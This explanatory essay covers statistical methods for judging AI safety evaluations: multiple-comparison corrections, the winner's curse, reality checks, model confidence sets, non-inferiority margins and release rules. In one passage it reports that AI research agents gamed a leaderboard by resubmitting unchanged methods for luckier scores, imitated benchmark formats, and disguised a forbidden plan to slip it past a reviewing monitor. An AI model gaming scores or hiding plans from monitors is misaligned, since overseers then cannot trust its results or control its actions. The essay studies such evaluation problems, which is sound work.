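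Another addition, a set of irrelevant facts, served as a control for the extra text. It apparently raised completion by 5.2 points, and the result passed the correction. When Zhao and Lin compared it with two rounds of baseline runs instead of one, the gain fell to 3.5 points and the interval included zero. The original result may be one of the false positives that a 10% rate allows, although extra text could also have a real effect.

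Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) got a less clear safety result in *PresenceBench*. They gave four language models a description of the user's current state, such as how focused the person was, and in some cases a policy for adapting to it. Human raters found serious safety failures in 6 of 72 responses with the policy and 1 of 72 without any description. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +15.7. The p-value was 0.116 before Holm's correction and 0.579 after.

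So the result was unresolved even without correction. The researchers call it "hypothesis-generating" and don't claim that the policy is safe or harmful. Most of the increase in the p-value from 0.116 to 0.579 comes from the other comparisons in the family, but readers could easily take the higher value as reassurance. The ratio of the two values implies that the family had five comparisons. With one failure at baseline, the policy would have needed eight failures for the difference to be significant without correction, and ten with it.

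The study treated its favorable results more leniently, applying no correction to them. In all eight comparisons, raters preferred the responses that used the description to the models' ordinary answers, and three of the differences were significant by ordinary 95% intervals. Judging by the widths of those intervals, two would probably remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. For the safety results, collecting more responses would help more than changing the correction. If the true failure rates were the observed ones, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take roughly 150 responses per version without correction and roughly 220 with a Bonferroni correction for five tests.

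## The best cell in bold

Many papers report their results without any such correction. They print the best number in each column in bold, and readers look for the row with the most bold type. Bold type shows only which measured number was best, but readers can easily infer that the method in that row is better, that the difference matters and that the method would win again.

The blog post *A Modest Proposal*, by a reviewer for a leading conference on language processing, describes a paper whose text claimed wins that its own table didn't contain. The reviewer altered the scores to disguise the paper but kept the differences between them:

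| Score | Best earlier model | New model | Difference | Claim in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 0 | Better |
| 2 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 0 | Better |
| 3 | 50.4 | 49.8 | −0.6 | Comparable |
| 4 | 62.9 | 62.5 | −0.4 | Comparable |
| 5 | 85.9 | 86.1 | +0.2 | Better |
| 6 | 140.8 | 140.9 | +0.1 | Better |

Two of the four claimed wins are ties, and both losses are larger than either gain. The reviewer calls this lying, but thinks the differences are probably all noise. If a loss of 0.6 is small enough to ignore, a gain of 0.1 should be too, unless score 6 is much more precise than score 3. The reviewer has also seen authors leave a rival's better number unbolded, or move it to another part of the table. The post proposes that researchers agree on which scores matter most, attach an error bar to each, and set a minimum difference that counts as "better".

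*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can make results misleading. One is *p-hacking*, summarized as "Flawed sampling when bolding SOTA results" (SOTA means state of the art), in which researchers run many tests and claim the best result without correcting for the number of tests. Leech and colleagues consider this plausibly accidental. They partly blame a publication process in which researchers evaluate their own methods and usually can't publish negative results. They don't estimate how common the practice is.

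In the invented table, the intervention would get the bold number in five of the eight conditions (A to E) and the untreated model in two (G and H), with a tie in F. If the intervention did nothing and each of the seven untied conditions were equally likely to go either way, one version or the other would win at least five of them 45% of the time. The result would be significant in this sign test only if one version won all seven.

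Counting wins therefore makes the evidence look weaker than it is, since A's gain alone is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also hides the loss that matters most, the 5-point drop in H, because that counts as one bold number, just like the 1-point gain in E.

### The winner's curse

The best number in a table is usually better than the true value, because a result is more likely to rank first when random error has pushed it in the favorable direction. This is called the *winner's curse*, a name that comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

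Suppose that the intervention does nothing in any of the eight conditions. Each measured improvement is then pure error with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The largest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best cell will show an average improvement of

1.42 × 2.0 ≈ 2.8 points.

With 1,600 items per condition, the figure would be 1.4 points. The bias is smaller when the true effects differ, because the best cell then ranks first partly because its true effect is larger. Partial pooling lowered the estimate of A's improvement from 7 points to 5.6, and the difference is one estimate of how much of the improvement was luck. The worst cell is biased in the opposite direction, so H's true loss is probably smaller than 5 points.

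Bolding only statistically significant gains doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the true improvement in a condition is 2 points, and a measured improvement has to reach 3.9 points to be significant. The significant results will then average 5.0 points, two and a half times the true improvement.

The winner's curse also affects the choice between variants of an intervention. Researchers usually try several data mixtures, penalties and prompts, and report the version that worked best. Suppose a researcher tests 20 variants in all eight conditions and none has any effect. If the variants' errors are independent, the best one will show an average improvement of about 1.3 points, not far below the 1.6 in the invented table. Picking the best random seed can also inflate results. Leech and colleagues cite a spurious gain of 1.82% on an image-recognition benchmark from choosing the best of 10,000 seeds.

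New items solve this problem too, because they played no part in choosing the variant.

### Automated researchers and the best of 150

Chen and colleagues studied a search on a much larger scale. Their AI agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
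- obedience to instructions hidden in data, known as prompt injection
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealment of uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the target model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result to a leaderboard. The agents knew which benchmarks it used but never saw the test questions. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run.

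Scores rose steadily for all ten failures. For seven of them, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers experienced in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues caution that the agents' figure is probably too high, because it is the maximum of about 150 noisy scores. The best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.65 standard errors too high on average. Each benchmark has about 200 questions. If a model passes half of them, the bias across four benchmarks is roughly 9% of the possible improvement. The true bias is probably lower, because all the methods faced the same questions and so share some of the error.

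The human researchers had about four ideas per failure, and the best of four scores is only about one standard error too high. They also couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed a check on general capability and scored above zero. A zero is easy to get, because one worsened benchmark makes the whole score zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable. They conclude only that agents can supply promising methods in numbers people can't match.

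Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A second monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

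Excluding these reruns removes only part of the effect of luck. An agent that submits 20 different but equally good methods has as many chances at a lucky score as one that submits the same method 20 times, and no rule forbids submitting 20 different methods.

Testing on data that the agents couldn't optimize against is a better safeguard. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden for each failure. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods did nothing, ten results in the same direction would be very unlikely (p = 0.002 in a sign test). The winner's curse can't explain this, since nobody had used the hidden benchmarks to choose the methods. But the hidden benchmarks weren't always very different from the visible ones; the one for power seeking consisted of other games from the same collection.

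Chen and colleagues used hidden-benchmark scores to choose among the leading methods for two further tests, so the chosen methods' scores on that benchmark were no longer unbiased. They acknowledge this and use a third measure, Petri, as the real test. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behavior over several turns, and a judge scores the worst behavior. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

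These checks support the claim that the methods improve on the untrained model, but they don't correct the comparison with the human ideas, which uses the scores the agents were trying to maximize.

A method with the best safety score can also make a model less capable. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the capability check because it reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

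In a separate experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimizing for the score on the Petri audit, which had been an independent test in the main study, so the 65% needs to be confirmed on a test the agent wasn't optimizing for.

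### White's reality check

Researchers don't always have new data, and economists almost never do, because there is only one history of inflation or share prices. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) provides a test for this situation. *Data snooping*, which White calls "endemic", means using the same data more than once to choose or evaluate a model. Researchers can use the test to check whether the best of many models really beats a benchmark, given how many models they tried.

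For variants of an intervention, the untreated model is the benchmark, and the null hypothesis is that no variant is better than it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate each variant's average improvement and note the largest.
2. Draw a random sample of the items with replacement, using the same sample for every variant.
3. Recalculate each variant's average and subtract its original average. This simulates evaluations in which no variant has any effect.
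4. Record the largest of these differences. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the recorded value is at least as large as the original maximum.

Forecasters resample blocks of neighboring periods instead of single items. Hansen and Timmermann point out that this test and its successors build on Diebold and Mariano's, because they also rely on the distribution of loss differentials.

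Suppose the average improvement of 1.6 points in the invented table comes from the best of 20 variants. If that variant had been the only planned test, its one-sided p would be about 0.01. If the 20 variants' errors are independent, the reality check gives about 0.19, because the best of 20 useless variants would do at least as well in almost one evaluation in five. Variants usually share the untreated model's results, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, p would be about 0.11. A Bonferroni correction would give 0.21 in either case.

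The calculation has to include every variant the researcher tried, even the discarded ones. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, applied the method to rules for trading shares based on past prices, and corrected for all the rules from which the successful ones came. If a safety paper reports one of 20 variants and doesn't mention the others, its readers can't make this correction.

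The reality check would also be incomplete for a search like the one Chen and colleagues' agents ran. The agents used earlier scores to develop later methods, so they would have tried different methods if the test questions had been different. Resampling with a fixed list of 150 methods doesn't simulate that, which is another reason to prefer new data.

### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

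White's test can lose power when the list includes noisy or useless variants. Suppose a researcher tests two variants. One has an average improvement of 1.6 points with a standard error of 0.7. The other is useless, and its standard error is 3.0 because the researcher tested it on only about 22 items per condition. The noisy variant would reach 1.6 points by luck 30% of the time, so adding it to the list raises the test's p-value from 0.01 to 0.30.

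Hansen's *test of superior predictive ability*, published in 2005, divides each improvement by its standard error before taking the maximum. The good variant has a z of 2.3, which the noisy variant now reaches by chance only 1% of the time. The p-value for the pair is about 0.02.

Hansen's other change concerns variants that are clearly worse than the benchmark. White's simulation treats them as exactly as good as the benchmark, which gives them a chance of producing the best score that they don't really have. Hansen's test resets a variant's true effect to zero only if its z is above

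−√(2 log log n),

where n is the number of observations. For the 3,200 items in the invented table, that is about −2.0. Variants below this threshold keep their poor averages and hardly ever produce the maximum. If ten of the 20 variants were clearly harmful, p would fall from 0.19 to about 0.10.

A significant result from either test means at least one variant beats the untreated model. It doesn't mean the top variant is better than the second, and the top variant's measured improvement is still too high on average. Romano and Wolf's 2005 extension identifies which variants beat the untreated model, working in steps much like Holm's procedure.

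### More than one bold number

The data often don't show which version is best. The *model confidence set*, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, is a group of versions that could still be the best. To find it, the researcher tests whether all the versions are equally good. If the test rejects this, the researcher removes the worst version and tests the rest again. The set consists of the versions that remain when the test no longer rejects. With a 5% test and enough data, it contains the best version in at least 95% of evaluations.

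Suppose a researcher compares the untreated model with three variants. The untreated model's average failure rate is 30.0%, and the variants' rates are 28.4%, 27.9% and 33.0%. The standard error of the difference between any two rates is 0.7 percentage points, and the errors in the rates are independent.

- With four versions, the gap between best and worst must exceed 1.8 points to be significant. It is 5.1, so the variant at 33.0% drops out.
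- With three versions, the threshold is 1.6 points. The gap is 2.1, so the untreated model drops out.
- With two versions, the threshold is 1.4 points. The gap is 0.5, so the researcher stops.

Ordinary bolding would mark only the variant at 27.9%. The model confidence set also contains the one at 28.4%, so a developer could reasonably choose between them on other grounds, such as which does less harm in H. The free Python package arch can help with the calculations, and its documentation lists the papers by White, by Hansen, by Romano and Wolf, and by Hansen, Lunde and Nason under *References*.

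*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, uses a similar rule for bold type. It trains and tests each model on several random splits of every dataset. It prints the best average in green and uses bold for every method that isn't significantly worse than the best. It checks significance with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses, and applies Holm's correction and a 5% threshold.

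In the example with four versions, this approach would also put the variants at 27.9% and 28.4% in bold. The main difference is that Erickson and colleagues compare every method with the top scorer, whose result is partly luck. The adjustment should correct for most of that luck, but their rule doesn't have the model confidence set's guarantee. The splits also reuse the same data. With three-fold cross-validation, any two training sets from one round share half their data, so the differences aren't independent and too many methods may test as significantly worse.

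A rule of this kind, applied to each condition of the invented table, would bold only the treated model in A, B and C, only the untreated model in H, and both in D to G. With Holm's correction across the eight conditions, both models would be bold everywhere except in A. Such bolding is a fairer summary than five wins in eight, but it can mislead. If H had only 100 items, its 5-point loss would have a z of about −1.3, and the treated model would be bold there even without the correction. Readers could then easily mistake "not significantly worse" for "equally safe". A safety table should therefore include a confidence interval for each difference, whatever rule it uses for bold type.

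### How often claimed gains exceed the noise

Older audits found that papers often gave readers no way to check their gains. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten examined ten highly cited papers published at a leading computer vision conference between 2016 and 2020. None reported a measure of uncertainty or a significance test. Trosten reviewed the papers alone and the sample was small, but it included the five most cited papers.

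*Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL through Standardised Baselines and Evaluation* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) retested published results on training groups of cooperating agents from recorded data. Papers in this field usually claimed success when their method had the highest average, often over five training runs. The retest applied t-tests to the published averages and standard deviations. In three of the papers, the proposed method was significantly better than every rival on 3 of 24, 2 of 12 and 10 of 32 datasets, or 22% overall.

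The other 78% of comparisons weren't necessarily ties. With five runs, a t-test misses many real differences, and on some datasets the proposed method wasn't in first place. The same caution applies to the other main result, that simple, carefully programmed methods matched or beat the best published ones on 35 of 47 datasets, where "matched" includes differences that weren't significant.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compares claimed gains with measured noise on benchmarks where an AI judge scores the answers. Anand collected 628 papers and coded a random sample of 312, of which 227 compared systems on such benchmarks. Only 46% of those 227 reported any uncertainty, and 20% stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation.

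To measure the noise, Anand had nine AI judges score answers from 42 systems, three times each. The *noise floor* is the smallest difference between two systems that would be significant at the 5% level. With a single judge, it includes the judge's preference for particular systems, which doesn't average out over more questions. With the usual number of questions, the floor was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a five-point scale, depending on the benchmark. The median of the 60 gains that Anand could convert to this scale was 0.28.

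Most of those 60 gains were on benchmarks whose noise Anand hadn't measured. The best comparison is for MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, where all 17 claimed gains were below the noise floor of 0.54 points. Their median was 0.17.

The floor may be too high for some of these papers. Anand's judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and they used a generic scoring guide. Using MT-Bench's own guide lowered the floor, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 points in a matched comparison with 33 questions. The floor also describes a typical pair from a varied group of systems. Two versions of one model probably appeal to a judge in similar ways, so a smaller difference between them could be significant. Most of the claimed gains would probably still fall below a floor adjusted for these problems, because the median gain is 0.17 and the current floor is 0.54, though a gain below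 the floor can still be real.

Asking judges which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a score, made them agree much more. It also introduced an order bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median gain of 7.0 points among 53 published win rates. Even with the order balanced, 70% of those gains were below the noise floor for one judge, and 51% for two. Researchers also chose which gains to emphasize, so the true gains are probably smaller still because of the winner's curse.

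A bold number can also be significant because the competing method did unusually badly. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on networks and other graph-shaped data. In 67% of the papers analyzed, at least one method scored significantly lower than another paper had already reported for it. In 38.5% of cases, replacing the paper's score with the better one closed at least half of the gap between the method and the best result on record for the dataset.

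Some of these gaps may come from differences in how the papers ran their tests, and Ritzert didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Ritzert also compared each score with the best published score for the same method. When dozens of papers have run a method, its best score is probably a lucky one, so the winner's curse makes the weaker scores look worse than they are.

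## Showing that nothing got worse, and deciding whether to adopt

To justify adopting an intervention, a developer has to show that it improved something and made nothing else worse. A *guardrail* is a measure that the intervention isn't meant to improve but must not worsen. Developers often report "no significant change" on their guardrails, and in the invented table that is true of E, F and G. But with only 400 items, a guardrail that truly got 3 points worse would still show no significant change about two times in three.

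### Non-inferiority and the margin

A *non-inferiority* test reverses the burden of proof. The developer fixes a *margin* m, the largest worsening they are prepared to accept. The null hypothesis is that the intervention did unacceptable harm, meaning that the true improvement is −m or lower, and the data have to reject it. With a one-sided 5% test, the requirement is

measured improvement − 1.645 × standard error > −m.

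The left-hand side is the lower end of a 90% confidence interval. With a margin of 2 points and a standard error of 2.0, a condition passes if its measured improvement is above 1.3 points.

| Condition (invented data) | Improvement | Lower limit | Significantly worse? | Non-inferior (2-point margin)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +7 | +3.7 | No | Yes |
| B | +5 | +1.7 | No | Yes |
| C | +4 | +0.7 | No | Yes |
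| D | +3 | −0.3 | No | Yes |
| E | +1 | −2.3 | No | No |
| F | 0 | −3.3 | No | No |
| G | −2 | −5.3 | No | No |
| H | −5 | −8.3 | Yes | No |

E, F and G show no significant harm, but they fail the test for ruling harm out. E fails that test even though its measured result improved, because a true loss of slightly more than 2 points is still compatible with the data. H also fails that test, and it does show significant harm.

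With enough data, a loss can also be statistically significant but smaller than the margin. In the scaffold study, Gringras preregistered a margin of 2 points. The average losses of 0.8 points with ReAct and with the multi-agent scaffold were both significant and within that margin. Each test still needs its own guardrail, because single models' scores on individual tests sometimes changed much more than these averages.

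*Equivalence* is stricter because it requires the true difference to be smaller than the margin in both directions. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), which requires the whole 90% interval to lie between −m and +m. In the invented table, the interval extends 3.3 points on either side of the estimate, so no result with 400 items could establish equivalence within 2 points. A guardrail rarely needs equivalence, since an unexpected improvement is not a problem.

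### How many items a guardrail needs

Suppose that the intervention truly changes nothing in a condition. With 400 items, the non-inferiority test passes only 26% of the time. For 80% power, the developer needs

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.40 / 0.02]² ≈ 2,500 items,

where 0.40 is the standard deviation of the item scores when 16% of the verdicts change. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple this to about 9,900. If the intervention actually helps by 2 points, about 620 items are enough, because the truth is then twice as far from the margin.

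For all eight conditions to pass 80% of the time, each must pass about 97.5% of the time. That takes about 5,200 items per condition, 13 times as many as in the table. Passing would certify only the checkpoint. If training runs differ by 3 points, as assumed earlier, certifying the *method* on one guardrail would take at least 14 runs, even with unlimited items.

Compressed models are a good test of what current sample sizes can show, because developers release them with the claim that almost nothing changed. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, mainly by storing its weights less precisely. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons of a compressed model with its original, each on one test or part of a test. The table shows how many of these comparisons were conclusive at a 2-point margin.

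| Source of the comparisons | Number | Equivalent | Significantly different | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community compressions of models from 2023 | 1,398 | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69% |
| One vendor's compressions of Llama 3.1 | 309 | 17.2% | 6.1% | 78% |

The newer models changed less, but most of their evaluations were still too small to show it. The two scores were identical in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. The standard error of that zero difference is 4.2 points, so the test can't rule out a loss of almost 7 points.

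The number of items needed depends on how many verdicts change, not on how hard the test is. For a 2-point margin, Singh calculates 2,164 items for MMLU, where 14% of verdicts typically change, but only 749 for the harder GPQA, where 4.8% do. These figures are right for a non-inferiority test but too low for the equivalence test Singh says they are for. An equivalence test has to rule out both a 2-point drop and a 2-point gain, so with this many items it would pass only 60% of the time when nothing had changed. Raising that to 80% takes about 38% more items.

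Singh also audited 16 published claims that compression had done no real damage. None stated a margin in advance or came with the item-by-item results a reader would need to run the test. Five gave too little information to assess. Ten of the other 11 had enough items for a 2-point margin, and whether the eleventh did depends on how many verdicts one assumes changed. The 1,707 comparisons probably look worse because many of them cover a single school subject or subtask.

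A safety study can collect thousands of answers and still have very little evidence for a claim of no difference. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) collected 3,600 answers from six models on 60 medical scenarios in which too much caution can also do harm. One hypothesis was that models with more safety training withhold more from patients than from doctors. The analysis of this hypothesis included five models, and each counted as one data point. The rank correlation was 0.10, which is far from significant. Gringras then tested whether the correlation was equivalent to zero, within 0.30 either way. The 90% interval ran from −0.79 to +0.85, so almost any relationship was possible.

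A second test measured whether models more often skip the steps that conflict with their safety training. It was also inconclusive, with an interval from −9.8 to +7.8 points based on 16 scenarios. Gringras correctly reports that neither result shows a difference or rules one out.

Adding test items doesn't help if the scoring can't detect the harm. In one study's scenario, someone is running out of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a schedule for reducing the dose when a psychiatrist asked, but refused when the patient asked. The study's main AI judge gave all ten answers a perfect score on harmful omissions. In a more detailed evaluation, which Opus itself carried out, the answers to the patient averaged 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where higher is worse, and the answers to the psychiatrist averaged 0.2. Two physicians who used the main judge's scoring guide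 largely agreed with that judge, so the problem is probably the guide. A guardrail scored this way would pass both a version of a model that gives the patient the schedule and a version that refuses.

### Spotify's release rule

Companies that test product changes on random groups of users have to combine many such results into one decision. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the theory behind the rule at Spotify, the music streaming company. In its basic form, the company releases a change if and only if

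- at least one success measure is significantly better, and
- every guardrail is significantly non-inferior.

In their example, a change meant to increase music listening has podcast listening as its guardrail, to check that people don't listen to more music by listening to fewer podcasts.

The rule applies a Bonferroni correction only to the success measures. It tests each guardrail at the full 5% level, because Spotify will release a change that does unacceptable harm to one guardrail only if that guardrail's test passes by mistake. A claim of improvement in every condition needs no correction for the same reason.

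False negatives, however, become more likely with each added guardrail, because each is another chance to block a good change. If the guardrail tests are independent and each has 80% power, a harmless change passes five guardrails 33% of the time and ten guardrails 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the acceptable rate of false negatives, β, by G + 1, where G is the number of guardrails and the 1 stands for the success measures as a group. With β at 20% and seven guardrails, every test needs 97.5% power.

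In simulations of changes that truly worked, with five success measures and five guardrails, the uncorrected design led to the release of only 26% of the changes when all the measures were independent. The corrected design raised that to 86%. The correction assumes the worst case, so it uses more data than necessary when measures move together. With almost perfectly correlated measures, it gave 95% power, above the 80% target.

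If A is the success measure in the invented table and the other seven conditions are guardrails, A passes easily and B, C and D also pass, but the other four block the release. With 400 items, the rule would block almost any intervention, even a perfect one that changed nothing outside A.

Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* explains the full rule in plainer terms. The rule also requires that no measure be significantly worse and that the experiment itself pass every check, such as a check that the groups of users have the intended sizes. The ban on significant losses can block a change that passes every guardrail. For example, it could stop a developer from adopting the ReAct scaffold, whose 0.8-point loss was significant despite being within the margin.

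These requirements cover only what somebody chose to measure. Chen and colleagues checked whether their automatically discovered training methods damaged mathematics, college-level knowledge or instruction following, and they acknowledge that the methods may have harmed other capabilities. They also didn't test whether the safety gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, so a developer who adopts such a method early in training has to repeat the guardrail tests at the end.

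### Why overlapping intervals are a poor guardrail

A more lenient check rejects an intervention only if the confidence intervals for the two versions' scores don't overlap. In H, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 25.5% to 34.5% before the intervention and 30.3% to 39.7% after. The intervals overlap, so H passes, although the loss is significant in the paired test.

This check is even less sensitive than an ordinary unpaired test. With 400 items, the failure rate would have to rise from 30% to more than 39% before the intervals stopped overlapping. If the true loss in H is 5 points, the check detects it less than 2% of the time. It reliably detects only losses of about 11 points or more.

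The check also gives a developer who wants to pass a reason to test less. With 100 items, the intervals are twice as wide, and the failure rate could rise by almost 19 points before the check rejected anything. A non-inferiority rule reverses this incentive because wide intervals make it harder to pass.

### Whether a test should make the decision

Some economists object to any use of significance tests to choose between forecasts. Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argues that a forecaster has to use some model and should pick the best one available. A more sophisticated model takes little extra effort to run, so the forecaster doesn't need strong evidence before switching to it.

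A test, by contrast, leaves a range of results in which it can't rank the models. Kunst simulated a choice between two simple forecasting models after ten forecasts, and estimated that the Diebold-Mariano test would leave the researcher undecided in about 90% of possible cases. Like Gelman and colleagues, Kunst finds it implausible that a difference is ever exactly zero.

Comparing errors on new data already penalizes complicated models, because their extra parameters are hard to estimate well. Kunst's most original point is that a forecaster who also requires the better model to be *significantly* better penalizes complexity twice and favors whichever model is the default. Kunst compares this to testing whether a significant result is significantly above the threshold for significance.

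Kunst's own simulations only partly support this. Adding the test generally led to better forecasts than picking the model with the lowest recent error, because the default was a robust model. With a different default, the test improved forecasts in some situations and made them worse in others. Kunst says the research is at too early a stage for specific recommendations.

The point about the undecided zone matters a lot for the invented table, because E, F and G are in it. On release day the developer has to either adopt the intervention or keep the old model, even if the result is "not proven", and keeping the old model also has consequences. The claim that switching does little harm is much weaker here, because a model that fails more often harms users, and the developer may not notice.

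That difference is also the best reply to Kunst. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy can be trusted to pick the more accurate model, but a team that has spent months on an intervention wants it to work, gains from its release and can find reasons to discount a bad result. A fixed error rate limits how often a harmful change gets through, however hopeful the team is. Spotify's related reason for having a rule is that decisions on mixed results otherwise tend to be improvised and to vary widely between experiments. But a rule works only if the team can't rewrite it after seeing the results.

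Weighing costs and controlling error rates can lead to similar decision rules. In *Why Spotify Is Not Using Bayesian A/B Testing* (2026), engineers at Spotify consider a decision-maker who adds up the costs of false positives, false negatives and data collection. The rule that minimizes the total, or one close to it, also limits both error rates. This is not true of a popular rule that stops a test once the expected loss from choosing the apparent winner is small. If the analysis starts with no information about likely effects, this rule releases about half of the changes that have no effect. That is the best policy only if releasing a useless change costs nothing.

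### What each mistake costs

An expected-harm calculation makes these consequences explicit. Suppose that users send 8,000 requests, 1,000 in each condition of the invented table. By the partially pooled estimates, adopting the intervention in A to G would prevent a net 163 failures, after accounting for 11 additional failures in G. For simplicity, suppose that the true loss in H is either 5 points (50 more failures) or zero. A two-thirds chance of the loss gives 33.3 expected additional failures, in line with the pooled estimate for H. Each of these failures is *c* times as bad as a failure elsewhere.

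The developer has four options:

- **Adopt everywhere.** The expected net benefit is 163 − 33.3c.
- **Adopt in named conditions.** The imperfect filter considered earlier catches 80% of H and wrongly flags 10% of other requests. Turning the intervention off for flagged requests gives a benefit of 0.9 × 163 − 0.2 × 33.3c.
- **Test more.** With 400 new items in H, the developer would detect a 5-point loss 70% of the time, and could then choose the best of the other options in light of the result. Suppose that the delay costs a tenth of the benefit.
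- **Reject.** The benefit is zero, and the developer gives up the 163 prevented failures.

| Cost of a failure in H (c) | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in named conditions | Test more | Reject | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 146 | 143 | 133 | 0 | Adopt everywhere |
| 5 | −4 | 113 | 102 | 0 | Adopt in named conditions |
| 20 | −504 | 13 | 33 | 0 | Test more |
| 100 | −3,170 | −520 | 0 | 0 | Reject |

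The same data can therefore justify any of the four options, depending on how bad a failure in H is. The developer might reasonably adopt the intervention everywhere if H is an unusual prompt format. But if H tests for help with weapons, the fifth of H requests that the filter misses could alone do enough harm to outweigh all the gains.

More testing is useful only if the result could change the decision. At a cost of 5, it couldn't, because the developer should use the filter whatever the new items show. At 20, the developer would reject the intervention if the test showed a significant loss, and otherwise adopt it with the filter. At 100, a test with 400 items is too weak to justify adoption. With 1,000 new items, a good result would justify adopting the intervention with the filter, and testing would be worth about 31, which is better than rejecting.

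If no filter is available because H is hard to recognize in use, testing becomes the best option at a cost of 5 as well. Testing is then worth about 32, compared with −4 for adopting everywhere and 0 for rejecting.

The calculation has no significance threshold, so it avoids the undecided zone that Kunst objects to. But it depends on two numbers that the data don't supply: the harm a failure would do and the range of losses considered possible. As with severity weights, a team that wants to release can convince itself to choose values that favor release.

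### Who sets the margin, and when

Choosing a margin requires the same judgment about harm, and the margin is just as easy to adjust. After seeing the invented table, a developer could choose a margin of 5.5 points, and every condition but H would pass. With a margin of 8.5 points, H would pass too, even though it is significantly worse.

Singh's audit shows how much the choice of margin can matter. With a uniform margin of 2 points, one claim had too few items. For a time, Singh used each claim's largest reported difference as its margin, and the number of claims with too few items rose to five, then fell to four after a separate correction. Singh withdrew that version because nobody had set those measured differences as a standard.

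At Spotify, the person running the experiment decides the margin, but Schultzberg and colleagues point out that a company can make some guardrails compulsory and still let experimenters choose the success measures. For safety measures, it makes sense to also have someone outside the team set the margin before anyone runs the evaluation. The team that built the intervention knows best what it should improve, but is badly placed to decide how much harm users should accept in return.

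Publishing the margin in advance also lets readers judge whether it is too generous. IatroBench includes six scenarios in which caution is the right response. For these, Gringras registered a target of at most 1 for the average omission score, and a separate decision rule that the upper confidence limit be at most 1.5. The average was 1.15 and the upper limit 1.37, so the models met the rule but missed the target. Readers can see that the half-point allowance was part of the plan. Researchers can still depart from a registered plan, though. Gringras discloses that 540 of the study's 785 detailed scores came from a pilot run that the plan had excluded.

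One margin rarely suits every condition. A 2-point rise is modest if the failure rate starts at 30%, but if it starts at 0.1%, the same rise means 21 times as many failures. For rare and serious failures, the developer should state the margin as a ratio or as a number of additional failures in use. Showing that any increase stays within that margin may take far more test items than an ordinary benchmark contains.

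If each new version only has to keep its failure rate within 2 points of the previous version's, ten releases could pass every guardrail and together raise the rate by almost 20 points. Developers can prevent this by also testing each version against a fixed earlier model, with a margin for the total increase.
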